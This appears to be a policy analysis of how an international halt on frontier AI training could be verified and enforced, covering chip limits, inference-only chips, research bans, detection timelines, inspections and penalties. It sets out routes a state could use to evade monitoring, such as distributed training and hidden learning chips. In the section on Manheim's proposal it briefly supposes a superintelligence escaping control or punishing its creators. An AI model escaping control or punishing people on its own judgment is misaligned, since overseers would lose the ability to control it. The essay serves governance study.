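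The parties could also erode the limits by granting exceptions. The head of the coalition's technical body could authorise them for activities considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, including some training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Each exception might be sensible, but a company refused one would point to those already granted. A complete ban on training would be a clearer limit. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests something close to this as a stopgap for American companies, which would have to use all their computing power for inference, meaning running existing models. Over decades, however, a total ban would rule out much of the narrow AI that supporters of a halt promise to preserve.

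### Many small sites and longer thinking

A state or company could try to stay below the cluster limit by spreading one training run over many small groups of chips connected through the internet. The MIRI draft already forbids this, because chips that work together count as a single cluster wherever they are, but each site would look legal by itself. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports simulations of such training and finds the original definition of a cluster too loose. MIRI therefore added a limit on memory, equal to the total memory of 16 H100s, to the existing limit on speed.

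According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites, for a total in the tens of thousands. People would have to install and maintain the chips at each site, and any of them could report the project. The simulation extrapolates from experiments much smaller than these runs, so the exact numbers may change. But at today's efficiency, distributed training seems a greater problem for detecting modest violations than for stopping a state from secretly building the next Astra.

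The computation used to run a model is harder to cover in the draft, because a developer can have a finished model reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times, without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons for longer or makes more attempts. None of the existing legal regimes it reviews, including the European Union's AI Act, imposes duties based on the computation used to run a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that the shift towards such reasoning could undermine laws based on the size of the initial training run.

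That hundredfold saving illustrates what might be possible, and it would not apply equally to every task. Letting a model make more attempts helps most when a computer can check the answers, as in programming. Still, a state could comply with every training limit and get better results from its existing models by running them on more chips. The MIRI draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting.

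The limit on clusters helps somewhat, because heavy use of a large model also takes many chips, and those chips would be in monitored facilities. Inspectors would then know how much computation a state was using, but they could not treat a large amount as a violation, since the agreement allows continued use of existing AI. The parties could cap the computation spent on a single task, but that would interfere with ordinary customers, and a long task could easily be split into several short ones. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates new paradigms and the use of more computation to run models as almost impossible to reverse, and distributed training as difficult to reverse.

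### How the limits decay

A fixed limit on chips becomes less effective as training methods improve, even if everyone obeys it. Historically, the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, an allowance of 16 chips would have to shrink to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three to keep the same capability out of reach. A year or so later, the allowance would be roughly equal to one high-end gaming card.

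The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the computation needed halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every five months would reduce it by a factor of about 5.3 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year. The tenfold rate below is hypothetical, for a world in which AI speeds up the research.

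| Yearly fall in the computation needed | A 16-chip limit must shrink to one chip | What takes 10²⁴ FLOP now takes 10²² | What takes 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP now takes 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 4 times | 2.0 years | 3.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 5.3 times | 1.7 years | 2.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 10 times | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 2.8 years |

The last column is probably the most important, because Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. At the threefold rate, a developer could train a model as capable as Astra within the legal limit in less than six years. At the slow end of the range given by Ho and colleagues, the 16-chip limit would take nearly five years to shrink to one chip, which is better but still short of decades.

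There is some evidence that small clusters benefit less than this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gains they could explain came from methods that help more as models get larger, above all the transformer. They also found that efficiency at small scale had improved much more slowly than others had assumed. If that continues, the limit on unmonitored clusters would last longer than the table suggests. The findings are less reassuring about large runs, because those methods help more at larger scale. Past gains are also an uncertain guide to progress under a halt, when researchers would be looking specifically for ways to manage with few chips.

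The draft lets the parties lower the limits as methods improve. The head of the technical body could make an urgent change immediately, but it would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either country could block a reduction. The country that had found better ways to use a small allowance would have more reason to do so, and a deadlock would leave the old limit in force even as better methods made it more permissive.

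A growing supply of chips also shortens the breakout time. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing power could keep growing during a pause that everyone respects, so a state that began to cheat later would need less time to pass the frozen frontier. Suppose a state's stock of chips doubled every year. A training run that took five months at the start of the pause would take about five days after five years, if the state could divide the work among all the chips. Better training methods would shorten it further.

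### Stopping the production of training chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause". Two of them, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but restrict some of the operations that training needs. Some could run only models that had passed safety standards. The pause would last about ten years, and the researchers assume that the United States and China both want it, provided each can verify that the other has stopped.

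Fithian and Holliday, with the economist Barry Eichengreen, describe one version of such a chip in an article for Mint. The manufacturer builds an approved model's design and weights into the circuits. Chips like this already exist, but they are not very attractive commercially because the built-in model is soon outdated. With no new frontier models, they would stay useful for years. As the new chips arrived, states would phase out the old ones, though they might keep some in internationally governed centres for open scientific work.

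"No new training chips" is a clearer line than a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and outsiders could check compliance more easily than with a rule about what happens inside a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require, and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. It judges that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. According to Mint, shipping each of ASML's lithography machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *The Closing Window* also considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, though it mentions the speculative possibility of making chips without giant factories.

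The rule would provide most of its safety margin only after the old chips were gone. If OpenAI could train Astra in four to six months, a government that seized a similar data centre early in the pause could attempt a run of that size in about the same time. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning existing chips along with the supply chain, and thought that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They left the chips in place because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Inference-only chips could preserve many of those benefits while the older hardware is phased out, which is the best argument for the hardwired pause over the MIRI draft. Until then, states would depend on inspectors to prevent training on the old chips, and on a fairly complete record of where those chips are.

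It is also unclear how much training an inference-only chip would prevent, despite its name. Some kinds of modern training consist largely of having a model attempt problems and then learn from the results. Inference chips could produce the attempts, and a smaller number of hidden training chips could do the learning. Manufacturers would need a technical definition that accounted for this, and each side would suspect the other's engineers of exploiting it. The pause would also encourage a huge expansion of inference, so it would do little to limit models that improve by thinking longer.

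Better training methods would weaken the hardwired pause, as they would the limits on computation. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say in Mint that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They accept that a single computer training a small model may be impossible to detect, but argue that going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Under the threefold trend, a training run that needed 300,000 chips in the first year would need about 1,200 in the sixth and 15 in the tenth. The pause would last a decade only if progress in methods slowed greatly or the states also restricted research.

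### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. This includes research on new network designs, training algorithms, ways of selecting or generating data, and ways of dividing training among chips. They call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" and want them to be as narrow as possible.

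The yearly fall in the computation needed is one argument for a research ban, and the risk of a sudden advance is another. If progress were steady, the parties could see their limits becoming obsolete and prepare for it, but an invention as important as the transformer could remove two years of safety margin with little warning. Someone might also find an approach that needs far less computation than today's methods, which would make limits on chips hardly matter. A research ban could not rule out such a discovery, but fewer people would be looking for it.

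The most practical objection is that research is hard to define and even harder to detect. The same mathematics can improve a language model or a system for reading medical scans. Safety research can also advance capabilities. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models safer, and it helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. A strict rule could therefore block the safety research that a halt is supposed to make time for, while a loose one would let companies relabel capabilities research as safety research. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but someone would have to decide case by case whether a new method mainly makes models safer or more capable.

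A state could also do the forbidden work on a small scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a state that experiments on secret clusters and then uses what it has learned in larger, monitored ones, which have enough chips for training. The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques is a sensible defence, since inspectors who read the training code would notice an unfamiliar method. It would not stop a state that both experiments and trains in secret, so the research ban and the limits on chips depend on each other.

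Other critics object on principle, because governments would keep track of scientists and decide which ideas they may pursue, and an authoritarian government could use the same powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow rules and shared control could reduce abuse. They also argue that a race would be worse for freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a serious argument for readers who think superintelligence is likely soon, but it does not show that governments would keep the restrictions narrow over several decades. A state that feared hidden research would keep finding reasons to widen them.

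The reply to the practical objections is stronger. A research ban can be useful even if some people evade it. If it slowed the yearly fall in the computation needed from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, an allowance of 16 chips would take almost seven years to shrink to one, instead of two and a half. Researchers who can't publish, recruit openly or test their ideas on large clusters would probably make slower progress, though nobody has measured how much slower. The ban is therefore more persuasive as a way to make the chip limits last longer than as a separate limit. A secret seminar would be a poor reason to impose sanctions, and in most cases others could not prove that it took place.

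Ordinary coding assistants complicate this because they can also do AI research. A bank's programmers and a secret laboratory may send identical-looking requests to speed up a program that multiplies large tables of numbers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers automated filters on everything people ask models to do and everything the models produce. But the filters would work only on monitored chips, and running a model takes relatively few chips. For high confidence, inspectors would need filters on virtually every relevant cluster in the world, and many companies would object to having their private work read.

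In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that development should halt before any model could do a substantial part of AI research, because afterwards an agreement would have to control the use of models as well as their training. If the employees who signed the July 2026 letter are right about how close the companies are to building such a model, a halt agreed now would need rules for existing models, and those rules would be more intrusive than any of the draft's limits on training.

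## Detecting a violation in time

Even a severe penalty cannot stop a project that nobody notices until it has succeeded. To stop a breakout, other states must detect it, decide on a response and carry out the response, all within the breakout time.

Suppose a government secretly gathers 100,000 H100-equivalents and starts a training run as large as the estimated 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP behind Astra. The run would take about 140 days. On day 60, a foreign intelligence service becomes suspicious. Scher and colleagues would give the accused government five days to explain itself. If the coalition then spends ten days agreeing on an inspection, one day getting inspectors into the data centre and ten days analysing their findings, the other states have 54 days left to stop the run. They could sabotage a data centre in that time, but economic sanctions would probably need longer. If the intelligence service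 had become suspicious on day 120 instead, the run would have ended before the inspectors finished.

Late detection still has some deterrent value, but only if the finished system leaves other states able to punish the violator. In the formula for when a violation is worthwhile, late detection reduces b, the chance that the penalty ends the project, to zero, but the violator may still suffer the punishment P.

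### A yardstick from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has set targets for how much diverted material its inspectors should be able to detect and how soon. The target amount, called a "significant quantity", is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The target time depends on how much work remains to turn the material into a bomb. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. Meeting these targets doesn't guarantee a timely warning, because the IAEA itself estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components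 in seven to ten days.

In AI, the counterpart of a significant quantity would be the number of chips that could do a dangerous amount of training in a given period. About 64 H100s, running at half their peak speed, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft's ban begins, within a year. A run the size of Astra's would take about 38,000 H100s in the same time. Nobody knows which number is closer to the danger threshold, because nobody knows how much training superintelligence would require. The number of chips needed would also fall as training methods improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year. If methods improve threefold each year, a run that takes 38,000 chips now would take about 1,400 in three years.

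A timeliness goal for AI would depend on cluster size. The table uses the same half-speed assumption. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which would halve the times. The last column gives their targets for bringing clusters of each size under monitoring after an agreement takes effect.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Target for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
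| 100,000 | 6 hours | 5 months | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 4 years | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 38 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 8 months | 380 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 4 years | 2,400 years | Year 2 |

A large data centre could cross the 10²⁴ limit overnight, so inspectors would have to monitor it continuously rather than visit monthly. A monthly check might be enough to catch a run on Astra's scale. Reaching superintelligence could take longer than these training times, because a project would also need experiments before the main run and more training afterwards, or less time if it started from an existing model.

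The targets also conflict with the draft's 120-day deadline for moving clusters into declared facilities, because finding the smallest clusters would take two years under the timetable above. Each small cluster poses little danger, but a state could use the delay to hide chips.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors can track chips from the factory or search for the buildings that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying mainly on tracking. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which contain AI chips, and developers may learn to train one model across many sites. But fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the plant, follow it to a declared data centre, and install cameras there to show whether anyone removes it.

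For chips already sold, investigators would compare owners' declarations with the sales records of manufacturers, distributors and server companies. These records don't show where smuggled chips end up. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for the five-month run described above, if one project could collect them all. The records may also be incomplete or false where a government controls the manufacturer. Estimates by SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by 50 percent.

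Investigators can search for missing chips by their power use. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Analysts can look for the substations, transmission lines and waste heat on satellite images. A state could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible. It could also put the chips in a plant that already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter.

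They consider satellite images and power data very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips or more. At 1,000 chips, they think satellites help only somewhat, and at 100 neither method helps. The earlier report by Scher and Thiergart was more cautious, suggesting that a search for data centres might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. Both thresholds are judgements, and a government planning a halt would want to test them by having one team hide a cluster and another look for it.

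Research can take place on a far smaller scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known technique could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But some ideas that work on a small scale fail on a larger one, so a secret laboratory would eventually want more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

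### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the owners use them for. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes letting American and Chinese inspectors work on site, read code, logs and staff messages, and question employees. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison seems plausible for a commercial data centre that has admitted inspectors. Military sites are harder to inspect, and the proposal trades some physical access for more automated checks at sensitive facilities, which are also where a rival would most expect to find a secret project.

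Some checks try to distinguish training from ordinary use without reading anyone's data. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large updates to its weights, while chips answering customers mostly send and receive text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and connections to the outside that can carry text but are too slow for training updates. The distinction may not last. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that training by trial and error needs little communication, so a developer could get round these limits, as with inference-only chips, by moving only the learning to hidden chips.

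Inspectors could also audit how an operator uses a data centre. The operator would record every job, and inspectors would repeat a random sample on computers that both sides trusted. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. If inspectors couldn't account for 2 percent of the chip-hours at a site with 100,000 H100s, the gap would equal 2,000 chips working full time. Those chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, but would need 19 years for a run the size of Astra's. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only totals, such as the share of computation that goes into training, won't be enough.

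Audits of this kind risk exposing commercial and military secrets, which is one reason governments might refuse them. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that could help. A data centre's owner would run an agreed program on private data and prove that the result was genuine, so the other side would learn the result without seeing the data. The proof covers only the chips and data that the owner submits.

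If no method gives enough confidence, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to make sure they stay off. This requires no new technology, but it takes away the benefits of existing AI that the draft is meant to preserve.

### People who might talk

A secret project would depend on researchers, technicians, suppliers and officials, any of whom might reveal it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways of checking a research ban and rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective against hidden projects. The draft offers whistleblowers anonymous channels, asylum for themselves and their families, and protection from confidentiality agreements. It does not pay them, because governments might see payment as bribing their citizens to betray them. Payment has a precedent at the US Securities and Exchange Commission,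 which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

American and Chinese officials would also interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields. The interviewee's own government could have someone present to prevent misconduct. That might reassure a government worried that foreign spies would recruit its researchers, but a researcher who knew of a violation would be very unlikely to report it in front of that person. Lie detectors would not solve the problem, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

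Criminal penalties would reduce the number of people worth watching. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Those who continued could include carefully vetted staff at military sites. If AI systems did most of the research, a project would need even fewer people.

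Whistleblowers also choose when to come forward, which might be in the first week of a project or after it has ended. A government therefore can't rely on them to meet a timeliness goal. But the project's leaders can't know who will talk or when, so the risk of exposure may deter them even if no one ever talks.

### Challenge inspections

A tip or a satellite image may point to an undeclared site. Any party could then ask for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to that site. The Executive Council can call for one only if both the United States and China consent. Once it does, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until they enter, others may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host country and the country that asked for the inspection must both approve the team. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year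 in its territory, unless the council changes the limit.

A violator could erase many records in 24 hours and might try to smuggle out a few servers, but it could not empty a hall of 10,000 chips unnoticed. The visit is therefore more likely to reveal an undeclared data centre than to prove what its owner did there.

Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets each member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory and gives the host no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. Perhaps governments did not want to make a public accusation that might prove wrong, or to reveal how they had learned of a site. They could be just as reluctant under an AI agreement, where hesitating would use up part of the breakout time.

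### What inspectors could use now

Physical inspections could begin immediately. Scher and Thiergart also think that governments could set up a register of chips and their owners in less than a year. Interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work need little new technology. Companies could have several employees sign statements that no forbidden research is taking place, although this would do little against a competent government that wanted to cheat.

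Chips that report their own location are further from being ready. Such a chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each answer would show the maximum distance between the chip and that server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that a design secure against the most capable governments was at least two years away. Sealed devices fitted to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

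A year later, Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that controls built into chips would take two to five years, but could not point to significant progress since the estimate was published. Limits on the connections between chips would be easier to introduce, because they need only small changes to current equipment. Most other ways of checking what chips are doing still need years of research.

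A halt agreed soon would begin with foreign inspectors and cameras inside data centres, because the methods that might replace them are not ready. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that access can often substitute for technology. Governments would have to consent to that access, and threats of sabotage are a doubtful way to obtain it, since a state can only threaten a project whose location it already knows.

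### Keeping the chips or dismantling them

A government could also break out openly, by expelling the inspectors and starting a forbidden run in a known data centre. Other states would find out within hours and have almost the whole breakout time to respond, but that time might be short. A run the size of Astra's would take 140 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only 14 on a million working together. Even an emergency meeting and a final warning would use up much of those 14 days.

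If states had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator would first have to rebuild them, which Scher and colleagues expect would take a decade or more. The work would be conspicuous, sanctions would have years to take effect, and a government that learned of the project two years late could still stop it. Their proposal keeps the chips, partly because they expect monitoring to work. Monitoring addresses only part of the concern, however. An open breakout would be easy to detect, but other states might not be able to agree on a response and carry it out within weeks.

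The ten-year estimate assumes that training methods do not improve and that nobody keeps a secret reserve. If the world had ten million H100-equivalents and one state hid 1 percent of them, that state would have 100,000, and its breakout time could fall back to five months. Dismantling would therefore make an accurate count of chips more important.

As an intermediate option, the draft lets the coalition limit how many chips manufacturers produce each year, so that a state cannot stockpile them for a breakout. Scher and colleagues also mention, but do not include, switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. If they worked, these switches would reduce the time needed to act to minutes, but each country would have to trust the other not to use them on a false alarm or during an unrelated crisis.

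### When most alarms are false

False alarms would be common in any system that looked for rare violations. Suppose investigators have 100 suspicious sites, one of which contains a forbidden project. Their first check, perhaps an analysis of power records, flags a real project 90 percent of the time and an innocent site 5 percent of the time. On average, it would flag 4.95 of the 99 innocent sites and 0.9 real projects, so only about 15 percent of alarms (0.9 / 5.85) would be correct.

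A rule that imposed sanctions after every alarm would punish an innocent site about five times out of six. It would also undermine the assurance that countries won't be punished if they comply. If one fully compliant country had all 100 sites, the chance of at least one false alarm would be over 99 percent. In the earlier example of a strong regime, a roughly 54 percent chance of wrongful punishment was enough to remove any reason to comply. An alarm from a check like this could justify questions, closer surveillance or a visit, but not a severe or automatic penalty.

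A second check helps a great deal. Suppose inspectors visit every site that triggers an alarm, recognise a real project 90 percent of the time and wrongly condemn an innocent site 1 percent of the time.

| Stage | Real projects | Innocent sites | Chance that a remaining site is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| After the first alarm | 0.9 | 4.95 | 15% |
| After the inspection | 0.81 | 0.05 | 94% |

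The complying country's chance of wrongful punishment falls from over 99 percent to about 5 percent, but the chance of catching the real project also falls, from 90 to 81 percent, because either check can miss it. The calculation assumes that errors in the two checks are unrelated. If a factory's owner can fool both the analysts and the inspectors with the same false records, the second check helps less than the table indicates.

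A short breakout may not leave time for an inspection. With 54 days left, states can send inspectors before they act, but with only a few days left, they may have to choose between acting on an alarm that is probably wrong and accepting the risk that it is right. This is a strong argument for arrangements that lengthen the breakout time, even if that means giving up some useful AI.

Twenty inspections a year would be enough in the example, where 100 suspicious sites produce about six alarms. With 1,000 suspicious sites and still one real project, there would be about 51 alarms. Inspectors could check fewer than 40 percent of them in a year, and if they chose at random, their chance of finding the project would be about 32 percent. They would do better by ranking the alarms with other evidence, such as smuggling reports or tips from employees. The coalition could also reduce the number of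 suspicious sites, because the draft lets it require states to gather their chips into fewer monitored facilities. A large cluster anywhere else would then be harder to explain.

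## Penalties and who decides on them

After inspectors prove a violation, governments still have to decide whether to respond. In January 1961, when the debate was mostly about how to catch cheats, Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?" He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a government only if that government fears the consequences will outweigh its gains.

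*Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) summarises why Iklé expected governments to hesitate. The injured country may have long-term policies that matter more to it than punishing something already done. World opinion is little help, because people soon forget. The violator can also exploit the weaknesses of international organisations.

Roberts adds two reasons, from the following decades, why governments may not help punish a treaty violation. Many members of a treaty have little to fear from a particular violation. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in making North Korea comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian countries showed little interest in making Iraq comply. Governments may also doubt the evidence. The Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using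 chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts suspects that some governments find it more convenient to argue with Washington about evidence than to join in punishing a violator.

A secret superintelligence project might alarm more countries than a North Korean plutonium plant, because the danger would cross borders. But the first violations would probably look harmless, and few foreign ministries could assess the evidence, which would consist of power records and chip counts.

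Iklé also doubted that a modest military response would deter anyone. In what he called a restorative response, the injured country does what it would have done without the agreement, such as resuming its own weapons tests. A country that cheats then gains if nobody notices or responds, and otherwise is no worse off than without a treaty. Iklé described this attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He thought that punitive measures, which go further, would deter better, but they demand a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which must spend more on its military and risk a faster arms race.

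In an AI halt, a restorative response would mean that the other states resumed training too. A violator caught after three months would still have a three-month lead, and the response would add to the danger that the halt exists to prevent. Punitive measures in another field could avoid this. States could, for example, spend more on conventional forces or offer security guarantees to the violator's neighbours. But a government that felt less secure might want superintelligence even more.

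### From fines to air strikes

The table lists the main penalties roughly in order of severity. The times are rough estimates.

| Penalty | Punishment or denial | Time to take effect | Main cost to the state imposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and prison for firms and researchers | Mostly punishment | Days for an arrest, years for a trial | Policing, and some lost research |
| Loss of chips and shared benefits | Both | Immediate for online services, years for chips already delivered | Lost sales, and a stronger foreign chip industry |
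| Trade and financial sanctions | Mostly punishment | Months to years | Lost trade |
| An end to reciprocal restraint | Punishment | Months | A renewed race |
| Cyberattack or seizure of chips | Mostly denial | Days to weeks, after long preparation | Loss of secret access, and retaliation |
| Air strikes | Mostly denial | Hours to days | Possible war |

Criminal law is most useful against a company that breaks the rules without its government's support. In Sonntagsblatt's interview *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, the German international lawyer distinguishes between fines, which give firms a reason to follow the rules, and liability, which determines whether the firm, the state or both must pay for any damage. The European Union's AI Act caps fines on makers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is small for a firm that expects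 superintelligence to be worth trillions. Liability would come too late if a catastrophe left nobody to sue. Prison might worry executives and researchers more, but a government that runs a forbidden project won't prosecute its own staff.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for denying chips to outsiders. Roberts notes that the convention prohibits selling non-members certain chemicals that are also important to industry. The MIRI draft would similarly allow only members to own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. However, an embargo would do little to stop a violator that already had the chips it needed.

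Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. Roberts was somewhat more hopeful in 2001, because governments had learned to act together and to target particular companies. He reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci thought sanctions had played an important part in moving North Korea towards the decisions Washington wanted in the 1990s. Sanctions on the United States or China would cost everyone far more. The two countries raised tariffs on each other above 100 percent in April 2025 and agreed to cut them about a month later. Sanctions over a training run would probably have to last much longer to have an effect.

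Only sabotage and force are likely to end a well-equipped project within a short breakout time, but governments would be especially reluctant to use either on uncertain evidence. An attacker that uses its secret access to a data centre for sabotage may also lose that access permanently.

### Choices in drafting a penalty

A treaty can specify the penalty for each violation or leave it open. If members agree on a penalty in advance, they don't have to negotiate one in a crisis, and a violator knows what to expect, though it may decide that the violation is worth the penalty. Leaving the penalty open lets governments adapt it to the circumstances, but a violator may conclude that they will never agree on one.

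Members also have to choose between automatic and discretionary penalties. Automatic penalties prevent the hesitation that worried Iklé, although legislators can still intervene. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, American law required sanctions that threatened wheat sales to Pakistan, and by July Congress had exempted credits for farm exports. Automatic penalties are also risky if most alarms are false. A sensible compromise would make small, reversible steps automatic, such as pausing chip deliveries to a country that refuses an inspection, and require a decision for anything irreversible. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further with its snapback provision, which made the return of suspended sanctions the default.

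Members must also decide how severe a penalty should be. A proportionate penalty is more believable for a minor violation and gives the violator a reason to stop. If a training run slightly above the limit brought the same punishment as an attempt at superintelligence, a government that had crossed the line would have little more to lose by continuing. But a penalty that only takes back the violator's gain doesn't deter anyone who has a chance of escaping it.

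Suppose a state smuggles in 1,000 undeclared chips, with a 60 percent chance that inspectors will find them. If it only had to give up those chips when caught, it would expect to gain 400 chips on average. If it also had to surrender 2,000 of its declared chips, it would expect to lose 800. The penalty might have to be higher than two declared chips for each smuggled one, because a chip that inspectors don't know about may be worth more to a cheating state than one they supervise. This kind of penalty outweighs the gain but is still small enough to use. It would suit minor violations, since a state determined to break out of the halt would refuse to surrender anything.

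### Manheim's proposal

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, wants a broad public agreement that anyone who defects should suffer more than they gained. He proposes that the defector's own superintelligence enforce it. A system that broadly shared human values would understand treachery, and if it learned that the world had condemned defection in advance, it could punish its creators or refuse to reward them. He thinks publicising the agreement early would make it hard to keep out of the system's training data. If the system did not care about the agreement, he argues, its creators would be even more foolish to continue, because they could not trust it.

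To test the proposal, suppose a government's project succeeds technically and a superintelligence under its control would be worth 100. The government sees a 30 percent chance that the system would honour the agreement, a 50 percent chance that it would obey its owner and a 20 percent chance that it would escape control, causing a loss of 300. Without the agreement, the system would obey its owner in the first case too, and the project would be worth 80 − 60 = 20. If the system honoured the agreement by imposing a punishment of 150 for defecting, the first outcome would be worth −50 instead of 100, and the project would be worth −25. Even if the system only refused to reward its creators, the project's value would fall to −10.

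A more confident government might put the three chances at 5, 90 and 5 percent. Its project would be worth 80 without the agreement and 72.5 with it. The proposal therefore has the least effect on confident governments, which are the ones that most need deterring. The violator's engineers would choose the training data and the system's goals, and a government that was secretly breaking a treaty would want the system to be obedient above all. Manheim thinks an obedient system would be disastrous for its creators. He may be right, but that would deter a violator only if the violator believed it.

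Manheim claims only that the agreement would improve incentives at least marginally and would reinforce other rules. That seems fair, and such a statement would have few drawbacks. Training AI systems to punish people would be less wise, because a system could be wrong about who had defected.

States could apply the same principle themselves, but they would have to act before the project succeeded, when they could only guess at the gain. Heavier penalties would also do more harm to compliant states that were falsely accused.

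### The MIRI draft's procedure

The MIRI draft leaves most penalties discretionary. Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of a violation notifies that member, the head of the coalition's technical body and the Executive Council. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself; the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

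Article XII defines these actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence in violation of the rules or is about to start. The actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, they come after milder steps such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

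The attacker must publish a statement, as soon as security permits, that identifies its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The attacker may not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they consider the threat of attack essential to the agreement, and because written conditions could help prevent misuse.

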